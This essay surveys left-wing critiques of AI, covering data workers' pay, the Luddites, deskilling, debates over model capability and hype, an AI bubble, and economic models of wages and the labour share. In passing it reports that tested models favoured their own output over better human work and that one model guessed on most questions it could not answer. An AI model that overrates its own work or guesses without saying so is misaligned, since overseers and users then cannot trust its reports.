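AI developers also need people to classify images, rate answers and remove abusive material from training data. Many of these workers are hired through contractors or websites that pay by the task. Kotaro Hara and colleagues (2018) recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks on one of these websites, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. These figures include time spent looking for tasks and doing work that customers rejected, which advertised prices don't account for.

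In 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a contractor with staff in Kenya, to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train software to detect them. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour and that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that they could earn up to $3.74 and that the $12.50 also covered other costs. The pay was not unusually low for Nairobi, where the minimum wage for a receptionist was $1.52, but the work was unusually unpleasant. Workers told TIME that they read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it asked for 70.

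Social media moderators have described similar harm. In 2024 The Guardian reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Kenya. They were suing Meta and Sama, so the figure doesn't measure how common the disorder is among moderators generally.

Some data work pays well. Mercor, an American company that recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists to train models, said in 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. The difference in pay is roughly what Babbage would have expected, since the buyer pays a lot only for scarce knowledge. But the specialists are also putting that knowledge into a form that the developer keeps, much as Taylor's machinists did. Their pay could fall once models have learned enough from them.

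### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites, who broke textile machines in England between 1811 and 1816, are the best-known opponents of such a transfer. Brian Merchant told Bateman that the Luddites had used machines for generations and often modified their own. They objected to factory discipline and to employers who ignored the laws on apprenticeship and quality. Cloth workers asked Parliament to enforce those laws, set a minimum wage and stop employers from paying them in goods. Some proposed taxing machine-made cloth to support displaced workers.

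Parliament instead repealed the old rules for the woollen trade in 1809 and the apprenticeship requirements in 1814. In Nottinghamshire, Luddites often smashed the knitting frames of masters who cut pay or made shoddy stockings and spared those of neighbouring masters. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot", since unions were illegal. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

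Merchant uses this history to argue that workers should control how technology enters their jobs. He has collected accounts from hundreds of people affected by AI, though he admits they chose to contact him. Translators told him that they now correct a machine's output, and that employers pay them less for this, saying it takes less skill. Even where AI replaces nobody, he says, a manager can mention AI when someone asks for a raise.

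In *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), Gavin Mueller argues that workers who resisted machines learned to act together, and that Marxists should help to slow technological change instead of waiting for automation to free everyone. He disagrees with Srnicek and Williams, who demand full automation. Mueller explains better how workers gain power, but he offers less to people who would benefit from the machines.

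Jon Bateman raised this problem with Merchant, using the example of a live translation device that would delight travellers but threaten interpreters' jobs. Merchant welcomed AI where nobody would have hired an interpreter anyway, but said he had no general answer. He also accepted that machines in worker-controlled workshops might have produced less cloth. The tax the Luddites proposed would have handled the conflict better than breaking frames, because people could still have bought the cheaper cloth while some of the gain went to those who had lost work.

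### Resistance, new skills and faster novices

Braverman's critics say he portrayed workers as too passive and employers as too uniform. According to Qin and Cheon, Andrew Friedman argued that close supervision provokes resistance, so managers often give workers some freedom and try to win their cooperation. London bus drivers have declined to switch on performance monitors, and some drove just well enough to keep expectations low. Such tactics can make a job more bearable but rarely change who sets the targets.

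Other critics stress that machines create skills as well as destroy them. Braverman answered that the new skills often go to very few people. He cited James Bright, a Harvard researcher who was "startled" by how little automation had raised skill requirements. At one factory with 700 maintenance workers, only about 1% needed specialised training in electronics. This was useful evidence about 1950s factories, but it left out the engineers, programmers and technicians whom other companies hired to design the equipment.

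The effect of AI on skill seems to depend partly on whether it gives advice or orders. Qin and Cheon cite a study by Holm and Lorenz that found workers at every skill level had less autonomy when AI told them what to do. But advice can weaken skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the fall.

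The strongest evidence against general deskilling comes from a call-centre assistant that suggested replies, which agents could ignore. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 agents and found that the assistant helped less experienced agents most. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. When the software failed, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before it arrived, which suggests that they had learned from it.

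The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best agents. This resembles record-playback, except that GE would have needed a machinist to record every new part, while the assistant could suggest replies to customers no expert had dealt with. The best agents gained little from it and received no extra pay for the conversations used to train it. The novices became more skilled but also easier to replace, because the company could now train someone else to their standard in two months.

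## The argument that AI is less capable than claimed

The call-centre assistant did roughly what its makers promised, but many left-wing writers doubt that most AI does. They make three claims that are easy to confuse: that language models don't understand anything, that the models aren't good enough to replace workers, and that talk of AI's power is marketing. Any of these could be true even if the others were false. For example, a program with no understanding might still do a job well, and a company might exaggerate the abilities of a product that works.

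### Form without meaning

The best-known argument that language models lack understanding comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The argument is that languages pair forms, such as written words, with meanings, but a model's training text contains only the forms. The model can therefore learn which words tend to go together, but not what they refer to. "Stochastic" means governed by probability, so a stochastic parrot strings together likely words "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, because people who see fluent text tend to imagine someone who meant it.

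Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the point in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of them. Then the other person meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't help.

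Early experiments gave the argument some support. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined BERT, a Google language model that had scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, close to the 80% that untrained people managed. They found that the presence of words such as "not" predicted many of the answers. When they rewrote the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than chance.

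Bender and Gebru worried that people would trust fluent text that nobody was accountable for. They describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated "good morning" in his Facebook post as "attack them". Clumsier software might have produced obvious nonsense, which the police would have been more likely to doubt.

The claim that models learn only from form has become less accurate, because developers now train many models on images and sound as well as text, and reward them for writing code that runs. Even a model trained only on symbols can learn more than the parrot comparison suggests. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on only lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could work out the board position from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that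 were legal in the new position. Othello is far simpler than the real world and has strict rules, so this result doesn't show how much of the real world a chatbot represents.

In Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, Gita Jackson argues that doing the same mathematics billions of times doesn't turn it into reasoning. That may be true, but chess programs also only calculate, and no human can beat the best of them. Jackson also complains that chatbots often miscount the Rs in "strawberry". That complaint is about performance, and newer models generally count them correctly.

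### Why performance is a separate question

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, point out that a system can perform a task well without having the general capacity that people associate with it. But this also means that a critic can't infer poor performance from the lack of that capacity. Bender and Gebru themselves wrote that language models had "bulldozed" existing tests of understanding, and asked whether this had taught researchers anything about understanding. An employer can measure how often a chatbot handles refunds correctly without settling whether it understands language.

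The argument about understanding gives employers a reason to be careful. A model that relies on accidental clues, as BERT did, may fail when the cases change, so a good test has to include unfamiliar ones. But Bender goes further and says, in a passage Kagan-Kans quotes in Transformer, that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". No improvement in performance could count against this claim, so nobody can use it to predict how well the next model will perform.

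### What AI could do in late 2026

The strongest case against AI's usefulness judges each kind of automation separately. Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), call "AI" a marketing term that covers several kinds, including making decisions, classifying images, recommending products, translating speech and generating text. They argue that grouping these together lets success in one lend credibility to the others. Software that transcribes meetings well, for example, gives a court no reason to let other software set bail. They accept that some narrow tools are useful, such as spell-checkers and programs that show radiologists which parts of a scan need most attention.

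Hanna told GeekWire that AI is "not going to take your job" but will probably make it worse, because the tools rarely replace all of a person's work. But Brian Merchant, another critic of the industry, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that he would "definitely not go so far" as to call AI useless.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) directly tested whether AI can do paid work by giving AI agents real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural plans. Judges decided whether a client would find each result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

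A system that fails more often than it succeeds can still take work from people. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $20 to run and $60 to check. A client tries the AI first and hires the freelancer only if it fails. If the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, the client spends $665 per project on average. If it succeeds 41.3% of the time, the average falls to about $432 and freelancers lose about two projects in five. This assumes the client can spot bad work with a $60 check, which is easier for an animation than for legal advice.

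AI has also solved famous problems in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the result came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and said that its model had found the core algorithm without human input. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. These results are difficult to reconcile with the claim in a New York Review of Books article, quoted by Kagan-Kans,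 that chatbots "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of earlier writing. However, mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof, and few employers can check a marketing plan that way.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. When staff graded the work by hand, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so asking a model to check itself isn't a good substitute for a supervisor. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data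 centre.

Some models still guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly in the firm's AA-Omniscience test. At that rate, if it got 60 out of 100 questions right, it would give about 24 wrong answers and decline to answer the other 16. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* put the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. Guessing is a serious reason to check a model's answers, but it is weak evidence that language models must always make things up.

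By late 2026, critics could no longer reasonably say that AI couldn't do valuable paid work, though they could still reasonably say that it couldn't replace a good research employee without close supervision. The effect on productivity across the economy is a separate question, because firms may be slow to use even a very capable system.

### When a worse system still pays

Kagan-Kans calls the left's contradictory picture of AI and jobs "practically Cubist". The picture makes more sense once the cost of bad work is separated from the employer's share of it. An employer gains from replacing workers with a worse system if

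W > C + sQ

where W is the wages saved, C is the cost of running the system, Q is the value of the quality lost, and s is the share of that loss that the employer bears. Customers, other workers or the public bear the rest.

In Doctorow's example of the radiologists, the hospital saves $20 million a year in wages and pays $10 million for the AI. If the AI's mistakes cause $30 million of harm and the hospital bears a fifth of it, or $6 million, the hospital gains $4 million while patients lose $24 million. Even if every dismissed radiologist finds an equally good job, the overall result is a loss, because the hospital and the AI company together gain at most $14 million. The hospital would keep its radiologists if it had to bear more than a third of the harm.

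Doctorow's "accountability sink" lowers s because the radiologist who signs the diagnosis takes the blame. Bender and Hanna give a real example of someone else bearing the harm. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a thief. The mistake initially harmed Williams far more than it harmed the police. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop making arrests based on a facial recognition match alone, which made such mistakes more expensive for the police.

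Commonwealth Bank faced a higher s, because it had to find other staff to take the calls its bot didn't handle, and it soon dropped its job cuts. Employers can misjudge Q, especially when a salesman tells them it is small. They are likely to discover their error if they pay for the mistakes, but can carry on much longer if somebody else pays.

This answers Kagan-Kans's charge of contradiction only if critics say that AI does the work worse and more cheaply, as the wide frame did with stockings, and give up the claim that it is useless. If AI did none of the work, Q would be the entire value of the job, and most employers would quickly notice that they had nothing to sell.

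Stricter liability, which makes the hospital pay for more of its mistakes, protects patients from bad AI and may protect radiologists' jobs for a while. But if the AI becomes as good as the radiologists, Q falls to zero and s no longer matters in the inequality. The hospital will then replace them whenever their wages exceed the AI's running cost.

### Hype and its critics

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats and inflates a company's claims about its technology. He complained that critics often accept a company's account of how much its product will change the world, then describe the change as a disaster. One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media's power to manipulate people. Critics who overstate that power make the companies' advertising look more effective.

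Doctorow thinks AI companies benefit from fear in the same way. In his Pluralistic lecture, he says illustrators earn so little that replacing all of them would hardly help pay for AI. He argues that AI art is useful to the companies mainly as publicity, because frightened artists help convince bosses that AI can replace more expensive workers. He also says AI executives love people who warn that AI could end the world, since a product that powerful ought to make a lot of money.

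Bender and Hanna object to the politics of such warnings. In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe. Answers reportedly ranged from 0% to 90%. Bender and Hanna call these numbers fantasy and argue that they draw attention away from people AI has already harmed, such as Williams.

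Luccioni and LaCroix make a similar criticism of protesters. They describe placards that show killer robots alongside figures for chatbots' water use, as if both concerned the same machine. They argue that treating "AI" as a single independent force supports the companies' story and hides the people who make the decisions. They are right that vague criticism leads to vague laws. But it is less clear how the companies gain when protesters succeed. The voters who rejected data centres in November 2026 denied the industry sites it wanted.

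The argument about marketing gives people good reason to distrust what companies say, but it can't show that a particular claim is false. A drug company profits from calling its drug powerful, but the drug may still be powerful. Some warnings about AI also come from people who aren't selling it. Yoshua Bengio, who attended Schumer's forum, is a university researcher, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Some socialists share their concern. Whether these people are right depends on what AI can do and how well anyone can control it.

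### Who is winning the political argument

Kagan-Kans argued in February 2026 that the left's doubts about AI came largely from universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress had disproportionately gone into industry, partly because they needed its computing power. Left-wing readers tend to listen to academics more than to companies, so they hear mostly from researchers who stayed in universities. Kagan-Kans admits that industry researchers may be too optimistic. He also quotes Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who doesn't share the "autocomplete" view. Bruenig says people distrust the industry because it had spent the previous decade or so promoting cryptocurrency, which he considers useless for producing anything.

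Kagan-Kans worries that the left will miss useful applications as well as dangers. He cites a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told him that people who want the government to do more should ask how AI could improve public services.

Merchant replies in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, and that left-liberal critics are responsible for much of this. He points to majority support for laws to restrain AI in New York, Colorado and California. He says AI executives also contributed by repeatedly telling the public that they intend to automate its jobs.

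The polls support part of Merchant's case. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported that 49% of people supported a moratorium on new data centres and only 16% opposed one. But Axios noted that Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left had both attacked AI as a threat to working people, so the left can't claim all of this support. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* found that 61% of people opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since February and March, while broader views of AI had stayed about the same. The campaigns may have persuaded people to oppose data centres nearby without changing what they thought of AI.

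Merchant and Kagan-Kans disagree partly because Merchant is talking about voters, while Kagan-Kans is talking mainly about magazines, academics and commentators. Kagan-Kans says left-of-centre politicians take AI more seriously than the intellectuals do. A movement can have public support and still be unprepared for what AI turns out to do.

Bracy agrees with Merchant that the left has made progress, but thinks the left owes much of its public support to the industry's bad behaviour. She says progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and corporate power, while conservatives talk about children, relationships and what it means to be human. At a conference in New Orleans organised by the Future of Life Institute, she found herself agreeing with religious leaders and right-wing influencers. She had never met 97% of the people there, and together they wrote a declaration on "pro-human" AI.

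Bracy is probably right that a campaign can succeed without settling how capable AI will become. But the policies it should pursue depend on the answer. Stricter liability might be enough if AI remains cheap and unreliable, but it won't do much for someone who loses a job to a system that works.

### What a crash would show

Doctorow's argument about the AI bubble starts with share prices. Investors pay more for a company's current profits if they expect those profits to grow. In his example, Amazon is worth $36 for every dollar it earns and Target, a mature retailer, is worth $10. Amazon can use its expensive shares to buy companies and pay staff, while Target has to rely more on cash. But a company that already dominates its market has little room left to grow. Facebook lost about $240 billion of its value in one day in 2022 after its growth disappointed investors. Doctorow concludes that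 the biggest technology companies have to keep promising investors something new, and that AI is the latest promise.

A crash would reveal little about the technology. By his own figures, Amazon's shares would lose 72% of their value if investors began to value it as they value Target, even if its profits and products stayed the same. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many internet companies disappeared and Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%, but people kept moving their shopping online. Rising share prices are equally weak evidence, since investors can overvalue companies as well as undervalue them.

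Doctorow accepts that bubbles can leave useful things behind. He gets his home internet through fibre-optic cable left over from the time of WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed after a huge fraud. He expects an AI crash to leave cheap chips, programmers who are good at statistics, and open models that can transcribe speech or edit pictures on a laptop. But he thinks most of the largest models will disappear because running their data centres won't be profitable.

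That prediction rests on confusing the cost of building a data centre with the cost of running it. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and brings in $1.5 billion a year. If its chips last five years, the original investors will get back only $2.5 billion and may go bankrupt. But someone who buys the site for $1 billion can make a profit by keeping it open. The models would disappear only if customers paid less than the running cost, or if every possible buyer expected customers to stop paying. A crash could still slow the development of new models, because investors have to fund the training up front.

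A crash could do great harm even if the technology survived. Doctorow points out that seven AI companies made up more than a third of the US stock market in late 2025, so the retirement savings of many people depended on them. He also fears that companies will fire experienced workers, lose access to the AI that replaced them, and be unable to hire them back. In Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), he calls worrying about whether AI can do your job a "blind alley" and says the real danger is the bubble. But the two are connected, because AI that does those workers' jobs well enough for customers to keep paying for it is less likely to vanish in a crash.

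## How automation could change wages and labour's share of income

AI that does a job well enough to survive a crash might still leave most workers better paid. Machines have replaced workers for more than two centuries, and wages have risen for most of that time. Karl Marx thought competition between employers would keep pushing people out of work and holding down pay. Aaron Benanav, a socialist writing today, blames slow growth more than machines. Most economists who study automation now look at which tasks machines take over, and some have asked what would happen to wages if machines could do nearly all of them.

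### Marx on machinery

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx explains how competition forces employers to mechanise, even if they would rather keep their workers. Suppose every mill makes a yard of cloth for $10 and sells it for $11. One owner buys a machine that cuts her cost to $7. She can sell at $10.50, take customers from the other mills and make $3.50 a yard instead of $1. The other owners must buy the machine or close. Once they all have it, they compete the price down to about $8 and her extra profit disappears.

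The weavers who lose their jobs join what Marx called the "industrial reserve army", the people available to replace anyone who asks for a raise. They hold down wages even in trades that have not been mechanised. Marx addressed the standard objection that cheaper cloth leaves customers with money to spend on other things and so creates jobs elsewhere. He argued that those jobs depended on new investment, and that a specialised weaver was worth little outside his old trade.

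He thought wages could rise while investment grew faster than the supply of workers, until higher wages cut into profits and gave employers another reason to mechanise. Machinery also made goods cheaper, so workers could buy more while receiving a smaller share of what they produced.

The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. That is close to what Marx described. But wages then began to keep pace with output, which Marx's mechanism can explain only if the "reserve army" of unemployed workers had stopped growing.

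Marx also expected mechanisation to lower the rate of profit, because he thought all profit ultimately came from workers' labour. In his theory, Morozov's automated car wash could still take a share of the economy's total profit, but an economy without workers would have no profit to share. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) models this for AI, with each automated task adding spending on computing and removing a wage. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks, each costing $10 in wages or $4 in AI. If 50 are automated, it spends $200 on AI and $500 on wages. If 90 are automated, it spends $360 on AI and $100 on wages. In Marx's theory, the source of profit has shrunk by four-fifths, because workers now do 10 tasks instead of 50. Most economists reject that theory, and would point out that the firm's costs have fallen from $700 to $460.

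### Benanav on slow growth

Benanav argues in *Automation and the Future of Work*, an essay he expanded into a book in 2020, that slow growth has caused the shortage of jobs that people blame on machines. He starts from the fact that employment grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus the rate of growth in productivity, or output per worker. If car production grows by 3% a year and each worker produces 2% more, the industry needs about 1% more workers.

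An economy in which output and productivity both grow by 3% a year adds no jobs, and neither does one in which both grow by 1%. If the number of people wanting work rises by 1% a year, after a decade both economies will be short of about ten jobs for every hundred they have now. A visitor to the first would see new machines everywhere and blame them for the shortage, but the second would have the same shortage with far fewer new machines.

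The first economy can still do more about it, because its output grows by 34% over ten years, compared with only 10% in the second. It could shorten the working week or pay generous benefits without making anyone poorer, while the second would have to take most of the money from somebody.

Benanav thinks rich countries have come to resemble the second economy. French manufacturing productivity grew by 5.2% a year between 1950 and 1973, but output grew by 5.9%, so factories kept hiring. In the early 2000s productivity growth slowed to 2.7% a year, but output growth fell much further, to 0.9%, so employment shrank by about 1.7% a year.

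Benanav attributes the slowdown to overcapacity, an argument he takes from the historian Robert Brenner. After the Second World War, one country after another built factories to sell to the same export markets. The glut pushed down prices and profits, firms invested less, and world manufacturing growth fell from 7.1% a year in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.6% between 2008 and 2014. No other sector replaced manufacturing as the source of growth. Workers without savings couldn't stay unemployed for long, so they took insecure or badly paid jobs. Benanav therefore expects under-employment to keep rising, but he doesn't expect mass unemployment.

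The arithmetic is true by definition, so it can't show what caused what. Output growth depends partly on productivity growth, because cheaper goods sell better. Benanav notes that until the 1960s manufacturing jobs grew fastest in the industries that innovated fastest, since their prices fell most. By contrast, farming's share of Italian workers fell from 47% in 1950 to under 5% by 2010, because fertilisers and machinery raised yields and people can eat only so much. He calls "nitrogen capitalism" the great job destroyer of the twentieth century, rather than "silicon capitalism". Customer service looks more like farming than like the early car industry, since few people want to ring their bank more often.

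He also points out that German and Japanese firms use about 60% more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than American ones, yet a larger share of workers in those countries still have factory jobs. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as he acknowledges, robots helped those countries take sales from competitors, so some of the job losses may have happened abroad.

In Jacobin's *Automation Isn’t the Cause of Unemployment* (2023), Benanav accepted that this is an era of "broad-based and even radical technical change". Workers' Liberty's *Automation will not abolish work* (2021), a review from a British Marxist group, argued that he had left too little room between "everlasting stagnation and total transformation". It predicted that firms would adopt machines unevenly, destroying jobs in some places and creating them in others. That seems the more likely outcome for AI. Bennett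 School's *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?* (2026) reports that American productivity growth has picked up noticeably. According to Fortune (2026), output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Job losses are harder for Benanav to explain in a growing industry than in a stagnant one, though one industry over a short period can't refute an argument about the world since 1970.

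### Which tasks machines take

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a collection of tasks, some of which a machine can do. In their model, automation has a displacement effect, because employers use machines for tasks they used to pay workers to do. It also has a productivity effect. Goods become cheaper, people buy more of them, and firms need more workers for the tasks that machines can't do. Technology can also create new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as programming the machines, and this raises demand for labour too.

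Total wages are the labour share multiplied by output, so the result depends on how large these effects are. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Output | Labour share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100 billion | 60% | $60 billion |
| Automation with a small productivity gain | $102 billion | 57% | $58.1 billion |
| Automation with a large productivity gain | $110 billion | 57% | $62.7 billion |
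| Small gain, plus new tasks for workers | $102 billion | 60% | $61.2 billion |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the small-gain case "so-so automation", and supermarket self-checkouts are one of their examples. Mediocre AI can be worse for wages than excellent AI because it can displace the same workers while saving less money. If a cashier costs $20 an hour and a machine that does the same work costs $19, the shop will buy the machine. The cashier loses $20 an hour, and the shop and its customers gain $1 between them. A machine that cost $2 an hour would displace the same cashier but leave $18 for people to spend on other things, some of which other workers would make.

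New tasks have created many jobs in the past. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that professions created since 1940 accounted for 60% of jobs by 2018. But such tasks don't appear automatically. In 2019 Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation had reduced American demand for labour by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks had fully made up for it. Over the next thirty years the reduction rose to about 0.7% a year, and new tasks made up for only half of it.

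Nobody knows whether AI will create enough new tasks for people. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu asks where these tasks will come from and says "I don't think we know those yet". The economist Servaas Storm argues that people will have to supervise AI and repair its errors, insecure code and "slop". These new tasks would support the labour share, but every hour spent on them reduces the productivity gain.

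### Acemoglu's estimate, and the same sum with larger numbers

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) used the task model to estimate how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. If a country spends $4.60 of every $100 on tasks that AI makes 14.4% cheaper, it saves 66 cents, so he estimated a gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade. American productivity, by comparison, has grown by about 2% a year since 1947.

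Acemoglu calculated each input from other estimates. Earlier research suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and he assumed that firms would find it worth using for 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments had found that AI saved about 27% of labour costs on average. Labour is only part of a task's total cost, so the saving on that total was 14.4%. The later rows of this table change these inputs to show how much the result depends on them, and are not forecasts.

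| | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI pays for itself in half of exposed tasks | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| The saving also doubles, roughly | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Twice as many exposed tasks, and half the cost saved | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The last row adds about 1% a year, which would raise America's long-run productivity growth by half.

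Later evidence has most clearly changed the estimated share of tasks that can be automated. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) observe that low estimates of AI's effect on growth are based only on models about as capable as GPT-4. Success rates on the Remote Labor Index have since risen sharply. The 23% figure came from a study of when image-recognition systems were cheap enough to replace people, and the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen considerably since then.

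The cost saving has probably risen too, but there is less evidence for this. Acemoglu based his estimate of the saving on experiments in which AI helped a person, as the call-centre assistant did. An agent that completes a whole project can save more. In the earlier freelancer example, the client's average cost fell by 28%. But savings on projects that suit AI don't apply to every task, as Epoch AI's tests showed.

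Acemoglu's method has held up better than his numbers, but it works best for small changes. It covers cheaper ways of doing existing work but leaves out new products and faster science. Omitting science was reasonable for a ten-year estimate in 2024, but it looks like a larger omission after AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026.

### When machines can do nearly everything

Automation can raise productivity and wages while reducing the share of income that goes to workers. In the model used in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in the amount of AI raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, so the labour share falls by about 1%. Wages rise but the share falls because AI in the model can replace workers fairly easily but not perfectly. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) likewise estimates that more automation would raise average wages and lower the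 labour share, although wages in some sectors could fall.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens if AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Suppose a computer can do an hour of a translator's work for $25. No client will pay her more than that. If the price falls to $5, she must accept $5 or move to work that takes a computer longer. The cost of running AI therefore sets a ceiling on every wage. (Restrepo, who now works without Acemoglu on this question, sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.)

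Workers' share of total income can shrink almost to zero even if their pay doesn't fall. Suppose all the world's workers together can do as much as 100 units of computing, and each unit earns the same whether a person or a machine supplies it. With 100 units of computers, workers receive half of all income. With 9,900 units, they receive 1%, although each worker earns the same as before.

Restrepo argues that total wages would not fall below their level before such AI arrived, because workers could always set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and refuse to work outside it for less. He admits that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy. Data centres are already part of the reason PJM's customers pay more for electricity, which is a small example of such competition. The argument also applies only to total wages. If better software suddenly lets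 AI take over the last task in which a group of workers was scarce, that group's pay drops at once.

This outcome needs far more computing power than exists. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, which makes the computers equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But computers can do some work, such as arithmetic, with much less processing than a brain uses. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that tasks people find easy, such as handling objects, can require enormous amounts of computation. If those tasks stay expensive enough to automate, the wages of plumbers and nurses could keep the labour share above zero for a long time.

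### Who would own the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a widely discussed December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel consider what full automation would do to inequality. They begin with the socialist economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer adds little. As the rich accumulated more capital, the return on it fell and wages rose, which kept inequality in check.

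Adding tools such as hammers makes workers scarcer relative to tools, which lowers the return on each new tool. If robots can do the work themselves, owners can keep adding them without driving down the return as quickly, and eventually almost all income goes to owners. About 25% of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. America's is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 under full automation. The highest recorded national figure is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

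Differences in saving would then compound. If two equally rich families live on a 10% return, and one reinvests nine-tenths of its income while the other reinvests half, their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year. After 50 years the first family is more than six times as rich. A family with no capital has nothing to compound and can no longer catch up by working. Poor countries would face a similar difficulty, because they have grown by importing machines for workers who had too few of them.

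Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share could rise a long way and then stop. Investors keep building only while the return covers their assets' loss in value and pays them for waiting. The rapid progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete, which increases that loss. Suppose a data centre earns 30% of its cost each year. If its chips lose 20% of their value annually, the owner keeps 10%. If faster progress raises the loss to 30%, the owner keeps nothing and stops building. Albrecht thinks capital's share might settle at 50%, 60% or 70%, which would still be an enormous change for workers from the historical 30–40%.

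He is less convincing when he says that labour would become worthless if machines could replace it perfectly. In Restrepo's example, the translator still earns $25 an hour when a computer can do all her work, because hiring her saves $25 of computing.

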